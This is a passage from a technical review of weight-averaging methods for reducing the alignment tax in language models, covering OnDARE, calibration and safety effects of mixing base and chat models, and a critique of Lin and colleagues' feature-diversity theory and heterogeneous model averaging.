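OnDARE beat ordinary DPO on the benchmark average for all three models, by 0.5, 1.1 and 1.3 points. It also scored 0.12 to 0.24 higher on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation whose judge's scores vary by about 0.05. The AlpacaEval gains for the Qwen models are too small to mean much. For LLaMA the gain is either 0.84 or 1.57, because two tables in the paper swap the scores of OnDARE and a related method. With IPO, an algorithm related to DPO, however, OnDARE lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's benchmark average from 58.1 to 57.0.

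It is unclear why the method works, because the push it adds is so small. On the smallest model, benchmark scores peaked at a μ of 0.0000005. At that setting, the push adds up to at most 0.024% of the instruction-tuning change over one pass through the data, which takes about 480 steps. The random dropping of updates does not seem to fully explain the gains either. A control that dropped updates but added no push scored lower on the benchmarks than the full method, by 0.2 points on the smallest model and by more than a point on the other two. The published error estimates cover the judge's scoring but not variation between training runs, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

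OnDARE is also less convenient than averaging because each setting requires a new training run and the optimizer has to hold an extra copy of τ in memory.

### Mixing in the pre-trained model

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, averaged a different pair of models, the pre-trained base model and the developer's released chat model. A ratio of 0 here means no instruction tuning at all, so their results don't directly apply to θ₀ and θ. They are still the most detailed results on what happens between two endpoints.

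Besides accuracy, they measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its success rate. The expected calibration error sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. If a model is 90% confident throughout and right half the time, its error is 0.40. Post-training made calibration much worse in all seven Gemma and Qwen models that they compared on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. On graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% with no comparable gain in accuracy.

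Their main method, spherical interpolation (SLERP), moves along an arc where ordinary averaging follows a straight line. For Gemma-3-12B the two gave nearly the same scores. These are the SLERP results for that model:

| Ratio | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Hard mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.22 | 40.7 | 38.8 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 48.5 |
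| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 55.1 |
| 1 (chat model) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 |

At 0.4, the mixture is more accurate on this benchmark than either of the models it averages, and its calibration error is less than half the chat model's. Hu and colleagues call such mixtures Pareto-superior, which holds for accuracy and calibration on the same benchmark. But the 0.4 model also scores 36 points lower than the chat model on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, so a developer who wants a chat model is unlikely to consider it an improvement. None of their mixtures, in any model family, matched the chat model on IFEval.

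The ratio of 0.9 looks much better for Gemma-3-12B, since it improves knowledge and calibration and lowers the IFEval score by only about one point. But at the same ratio, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 73.0 to 39.2 on IFEval, although its calibration error on the science questions dropped from 0.32 to 0.08. With ordinary linear averaging, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.3 at a ratio of 0.3, 27.0 at 0.4 and 50.1 at 0.5. Whatever caused those jumps, a developer can't infer the quality of a mixture from results at nearby ratios and has to test the exact model that will be released.

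Hu and colleagues found that accuracy improved more in larger models. The 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemmas gained more than four points on MMLU-Pro. Mixing the weights also restored some variety to the models' writing. Ratios above 1, which go past the chat model, badly hurt performance. At 2.0, Gemma-3-12B scored 10.4 on IFEval and 0.6 on hard mathematics.

### What happens to safety training

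Averaging may restore the base model's faults along with its abilities. On ToxiGen, a test built from hateful and harmless statements about minority groups, the Gemma-3-12B chat model scored 86.4 and the base model 43.2, where higher is safer. When the average gave the chat model a weight of 0.9, the score fell to 58.2. A drop in proportion to the weights would have left it at about 82. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 82.8 to 58.1 at the same ratio. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge changed by only a few points.

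Hu and colleagues reply that because the base model is already public, it sets a "Safety Floor", meaning that any mixture is at least as safe as the base and releasing one adds no new risk. Their own results contradict the first claim, since every Qwen mixture scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, below the base model's 60.3. The margin is small, but it shows that a mixture can score outside the range of the two models it averages.

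The second part of the argument is somewhat convincing about misuse by people who could download the base model anyway. It doesn't apply to users of a product, who would otherwise have had the chat model, or to a company that keeps its base model secret. A base model is also awkward to use as an assistant, whereas the Gemma mixture at 0.9 follows instructions almost as well as the chat model but has lost about two-thirds of the chat model's gain on ToxiGen. There may not have been a public model with that combination before.

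ToxiGen is a narrow test, though. In the standard version in the evaluation software that Hu and colleagues used, the model labels statements as hateful or not. This measures recognition and is weak evidence of what the model would write or refuse. Gemma's score is exactly 43.2 at every ratio from 0 to 0.3, which suggests that it gives the same label every time.

The gradient projection experiments of Sun and colleagues bear more directly on refusals, and they also used models from before and after DPO. Averaging the two removed about 60% of the resistance to harmful requests that Llama had gained from DPO. When the purpose of preference training is safety, losing reward through averaging makes the model less safe.

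### Averaging in developers' practice

Some developers average checkpoints after post-training for the same reason as Lin and colleagues, to recover abilities lost in training. The closest example is in *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025), a report on a reasoning model. Further reinforcement learning had made the model better at calling functions and answering from company documents, but slightly worse at competition mathematics. The released model is a weighted average of one checkpoint from before that training (30%) and two from after it (30% and 40%). The training used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same question, so it was not necessarily preference training, but the problem and the remedy were the same.

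In *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*, Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues at Orange (2026) taught Qwen3 models Wolof, the main language of Senegal, and tried averaging weights to limit forgetting. After instruction tuning, the best mixture was 40% original model and 60% adapted model. After DPO, it was equal thirds of the original, instruction-tuned and DPO models. The benefit varied with model size, possibly because the researchers had tuned the settings only on the 8-billion-parameter model. They found these ratios by trial and error, and the results don't support a universal value such as 0.2.

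Averaging doesn't always produce a useful mixture. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (2025) reports on mixtures of two vision-language models, one fine-tuned on long worked solutions and the other trained by reinforcement learning. As the share of the fine-tuned model grew, scores rose on one mathematics benchmark and fell on the other four, so the mixtures mostly traded one model's strengths for the other's.

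Developers also average checkpoints at the end of pre-training. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six checkpoints, which lie close together on one training run, to smooth out noise. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tested similar averages and found small gains in German, but kept the unmerged checkpoint as the main base model. Neither case is much evidence about the alignment tax, because no preference training took place between the checkpoints.

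## Why might averaging work, and do separate ratios for different layers improve it?

On OpenLLaMA-3B, averaging the weights from before and after RLHF undid a larger share of the damage from RLHF than of the benefits, though one would expect the shares to be similar. Lin and colleagues explain this with a theory about the diversity of the features a model relies on. They also used the theory to design heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), which gives each group of layers its own averaging ratio.

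### How two wrong models can produce a right answer

The theory comes from *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, an earlier paper on image classification by some of the same researchers (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023). A feature here is any clue in the input that points to an answer. In the paper's example, two models sort pictures into dogs, cows and camels. Both use the animal's shape, but one also relies on the background and the other on the fur. Given a dog with brown fur standing on grass, the first model scores the three animals 0.4, 0.6 and 0 and picks the cow, because the cows in its training pictures stood on grass. The second scores them 0.4, 0 and 0.6 and picks the camel. Both models give the dog 0.4 based on its shape, but their errors favor different animals, so the averaged scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which makes the dog the top choice.

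Something like this happens in real models. CLIP, an image model, averaged 58.1% accuracy on five variants of the ImageNet photo collection before fine-tuning and 53.8% after it. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning gave 63.0%, and the averaged model correctly classified many images that both original models got wrong.

A more controlled experiment in the 2023 paper used pictures of digits with 32 colour patches, each an unreliable clue to the digit. In one setting, two networks scored 71.1% and 71.8% alone, and 78.6% when their outputs were averaged. With only one patch per picture, both networks learned the same clue and averaging didn't improve the score. This is good evidence for the diversity argument, at least when both models do the same task.

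### Proposition 5.1

To apply the argument to RLHF, Lin and colleagues imagine two models, one standing for θ₀, which is good at the benchmarks, and the other for the RLHF model θ, which is good at earning reward. Each relies on n weak features, n_o of them shared. Each feature fails with probability p, and a failed feature points to a class at random.

Proposition 5.1 compares the gain from averaging when the two tasks have the same set of possible answers with the gain when they have no answers in common:

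gain(same) − gain(unrelated) = F_p(√2(1 − p)n / √(n + n_o)) − F_p((1 − p)√n) ≥ 0

The first term on the right is the averaged model's accuracy on the shared task, and the second is a single model's. F_p is an increasing function based on the normal distribution. With two classes, F_p(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x/√(p(2 − p)).

With two classes, p = 0.5 and n = 8, half the failed features point to the right class by chance, so each feature is right 75% of the time. If each right feature adds 1 and each wrong one subtracts 1, a single model's total has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.45. The mean is 1.63 standard deviations above zero, which gives an accuracy of about 94.9%.

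When two such models share two of their eight features, averaging them counts the two shared features twice and the other twelve once. The total has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3.87, and accuracy rises from 94.9% to 98.1%. If the models share all eight features, averaging only doubles each feature's contribution, and accuracy stays at 94.9%. Averaging therefore helps most when the tasks are similar but the models rely on different features.

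### The formula describes averaged outputs

This calculation adds the two models' outputs, whereas weight averaging combines their weights into a single new model. The proof of Proposition 5.1 takes its formula from a result about averaged outputs in the 2023 paper, although the definition of averaging just before it concerns weights.

The difference matters because the model in the theory has two sets of weights, one that selects features and one that turns them into class scores. Averaging doubles a shared feature's share in both sets, relative to a feature that only one model uses. The two effects multiply, so the shared feature counts four times as much. For two models of the same task, accuracy should then be

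F_p(√2(1 − p)(n + n_o) / √(n + 7n_o))

This agrees with the separate result for averaged weights in the paper by Lin and colleagues from 2023, once its perfectly reliable features are left out. The gain is positive when the models share fewer than half their features, zero at exactly half, and slightly negative between half and all. The same correction changes the result for unrelated tasks, where shared features count twice and the others once. Neither paper gives the following figures, which apply these vote counts to the example above:

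| Shared features | One model | Averaged outputs, same task | Averaged weights, same task | Averaged weights, unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| 2 | 94.9% | 98.1% | 95.9% | 93.9% |
| 4 | 94.9% | 97.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% |
| 6 | 94.9% | 96.0% | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| 8 | 94.9% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 94.9% |

The broad claim still holds, since averaging weights never does worse for similar tasks than for unrelated ones. But the benefit shrinks quickly, falling from 3.2 points to 1.0 with two shared features.

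The original formula can be partly defended. The 2023 paper shows that in a two-layer network close to its starting point, averaging weights and averaging outputs differ mainly by a term that multiplies the changes in the two layers together. If RLHF moves the weights only a little, this term is small and the formula for outputs may be a fair approximation. That would justify the formula for real networks, though not for the proposition's simplified model.

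### What the theory leaves unexplained

The theory as printed predicts that, even for unrelated tasks, the averaged model should match θ₀ on the benchmarks and θ on reward. In the experiments, averaging reduced forgetting but also reduced reward.

The theory doesn't predict this because it allows almost no interference between tasks. It assumes that features are independent, and the proof compares only the possible answers to the task at hand, so a model trained on one task can't push the average towards an answer from another. A language model, however, chooses every word from the same vocabulary, whatever the task. When Ren and colleagues averaged models trained for different tasks, performance fell by 22% on average after supervised fine-tuning and by 17% after reinforcement learning. With TIES, a merging method that drops small weight changes and resolves conflicts between the rest, the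 loss after reinforcement learning was only 7.1%. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from conflicts that the theory leaves out. The corrected calculation does produce a loss for unrelated tasks, but only about one point in the example.

The theory also predicts little or no gain when the two models share most of their features, which they presumably do, since RLHF starts from θ₀ and usually changes it only modestly. And the theory covers only an equal average, so it can't explain the recommended ratio of 0.2 or the shape of the curve between the two models.

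In the image experiments, fine-tuned CLIP had an average confidence above 70% on a set of images where it was right only 37% of the time. Lin and colleagues argue that such an overconfident model can dominate the average even when it is wrong. Training CLIP in ways that reduce overconfidence raised the averaged model's accuracy from 63.0% to 64.9%. Hu and colleagues found that chat models also tend to be overconfident, so the same remedy might improve averages of language models.

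### Averaging one part of the model at a time

Neural networks tend to process simple features in their early layers and more task-specific ones later. Lin and colleagues reason that benchmarks and preference training both benefit from good representations of words, so the two tasks should be most similar in the early layers. If the theory is right, averaging should help most in those layers.

They tested this by dividing OpenLLaMA-3B's 26 layers into an input part (layers 1 to 8), a middle part (9 to 17) and an output part (18 to 26). Starting from the RLHF model, they averaged one part with the corresponding part of θ₀ and left the other two unchanged. Averaging the input part raised both the reward and the reading score, while averaging the other parts gave clearly different trade-offs. The improvement from averaging the input part also appeared with DPO and PPO. Zephyr-7B-β showed similar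 trends when a public preference model, PairRM, judged the responses.

This is the most interesting result in the paper, because restoring old weights is supposed to lower reward. It fits the theory's prediction, but a simpler explanation is that RLHF may have made changes to the early layers that were useless or harmful even for reward. Partly removing those changes would then help without combining any features. Replacing the input part completely with the old layers could separate these explanations. If that worked as well as averaging, diversity would be unnecessary. If a mixture beat both the old and the new layers, the diversity argument would be much stronger.

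Lin and colleagues next tried unequal ratios chosen by hand. They set α to 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 throughout the model, then lowered it by 0.1 in either the output part alone or both the middle and output parts. Some of these combinations beat uniform averaging across several benchmarks.

These combinations are hard to reconcile with the first experiment. In the paper's formula, α is the RLHF model's share, so the successful combinations kept more of the RLHF changes in the input part than in the output part, whereas the first experiment favoured moving the input part back towards θ₀. The paper's illustration of HMA also gives the input part the smallest RLHF share, at 0.3 compared with 0.5 and 0.7 for the other parts. These results would fit together better if α were the starting model's share in the experiments, which adds to the doubt about what 0.2 means. The evidence isn't conclusive, since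 the best ratio for one part may depend on the others.

### How HMA chooses the ratios

HMA automates the choice of ratios. Ideally, it would find the combination with the highest reward for a given mean ratio, but this would require another round of reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues use a cheaper substitute:

1. Run RLHF as usual to get θ.
2. Have θ respond to the RLHF training prompts, and draw about 2,000 responses from the 5,000 with the highest rewards.
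3. Divide the layers into K groups, three by default, and fix the mean ratio α.
4. Adjust the K ratios by gradient-based training so that the averaged model gives these responses the highest possible probability, with both sets of original weights held fixed.

To keep the mean constant during training, HMA computes the ratios from unrestricted numbers s₁ to s_K:

αᵢ = Kα · (σ(sᵢ) + ε) / Σⱼ(σ(sⱼ) + ε)

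The sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger ε keeps the ratios closer together. Suppose K = 3, α = 0.2, ε = 0.5, and training gives s = (1.1, 0, −1.1). The sigmoids are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Adding ε gives 1.25, 1 and 0.75, which sum to 3, so the ratios are 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, with the required mean of 0.2.

The printed formula omits the factor K. Without it, the ratios would be 0.083, 0.067 and 0.05, with a mean of only 0.067. The paper also states that each ratio lies between 0.2α and 0.5α when K = 3 and ε = 1, but this range comes from the formula without K, and the correct range is 0.6α to 1.5α. If the code contains the same error, HMA and uniform averaging have different mean ratios at the same nominal α. That would not invalidate a comparison of their whole reward–forgetting curves, but it would matter to anyone adopting a particular α.

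The fitting step doesn't measure forgetting. The responses come from θ, so without a fixed mean the best fit would probably be close to θ itself, with every ratio near 1. Only the fixed mean and an optional penalty on ratios far from α prevent this. Fixing the mean limits forgetting only if a given change in the ratio causes about the same forgetting in every part of the model, and the layer experiment gives good reason to doubt that. HMA could raise the reward by using more of the RLHF weights in the parts of the model where they do the most damage to old skills.

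This design has the advantage of needing no examples of the abilities it is meant to protect. Lin and colleagues compared HMA with AdaMerging, a 2023 method by Enneng Yang and colleagues that learns ratios from task-specific data. They gave AdaMerging labelled reading comprehension examples and let it fit a ratio for each of the 26 layers. The resulting models did poorly on common sense. This supports the concern that fitting ratios to one ability can neglect others, but AdaMerging had many more ratios to fit than HMA, so the choice of data may not be the only cause. HMA also relies on a single kind of data, high-reward responses.

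### Does HMA improve on uniform averaging?

In the plots for OpenLLaMA-3B, HMA gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than uniform averaging with all three RLHF algorithms. The differences are modest in absolute terms. In the version published by Lin and colleagues, the whole plot of reward against reading for rejection sampling covers one point of reward and 3.5 points of F1.

Dividing the layers into three groups worked slightly better than using six or nine, though all of these divisions beat uniform averaging. At the same mean ratio, using more groups raised reward but lowered reading scores. Lin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Another possible explanation is that the fixed mean doesn't fully control forgetting, so extra ratios give the fitting step more ways to raise reward while lowering reading scores.

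Lin and colleagues also tried more settings for HMA than for uniform averaging. For each model, they searched ten values of ε, from 0 to 0.9, "to get the best model", but did not state how they chose it. If they used the same benchmarks as in the plots, part of HMA's lead could come from this selection. A fair test would require choosing ε on separate data and searching α similarly finely for uniform averaging.

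Besides the GPT-4 win rates of the two Zephyr models, Lin and colleagues measured their benchmark scores with and without HMA:

| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β | Zephyr-7B-β with HMA | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Zephyr-7B-Gemma with HMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 | 8.10% | 9.32% | 11.3% | 11.5% |
| Reading (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
| Common sense | 66.34% | 66.55% | 66.3% | 66.4% |
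| Translation (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

Every score went up, but the table compares HMA only with the unaveraged models. Uniform averaging might have produced the same gains, so we can't tell from these results whether separate ratios help. HMA did better than uniform averaging in the only direct comparison for Zephyr-7B-β, which used PairRM as the judge.

The gains in win rate could also be due to chance. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate of 8.10% has a standard error of up to √(0.081 × 0.919 / 805), or about one percentage point. If the two scores were independent, the gain of 1.22 points for Zephyr-7B-β would have a standard error of about 1.4. The true figure is probably smaller because both models answered the same prompts, but calculating it would require results for individual prompts. The gain of 0.2 points for Zephyr-7B-Gemma is too small to distinguish from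 chance. The reading gains of 1.5 and 1.3 points are more credible because SQuAD and DROP each have thousands of test questions.

### Later work on merging by layer

Some later research also treats layers differently when merging models, though with other aims. In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) joined the lower layers of an aligned model to the upper layers of its pre-trained base model, which is equivalent to a ratio of 1 up to some layer and 0 above it. They tried every split in versions of LLaMA 2 and Qwen 2.5 with about seven billion parameters, and generated ten outputs per input from each model, using 500 inputs per task.

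As the aligned model supplied more of the layers, the outputs' variety in meaning generally fell from the base model's level towards the aligned model's. In LLaMA 2, translations and summaries generally improved at the same time. Some splits produced more varied wording than either original model. The results for Qwen are harder to interpret. Its aligned model did worse than its base model on both tasks, probably because the prompts did not use the aligned model's chat format.

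These results support the idea that layers at different depths affect different properties of the output. Sumita and colleagues set the split by hand, so the results don't test HMA's way of choosing ratios. They also measured variety and quality, while Lin and colleagues measured reward and forgetting. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) is less closely related to the alignment tax. It uses merging to balance helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in models that are already aligned, and it distinguishes conflicts between these goals from the loss of pre-trained abilities.
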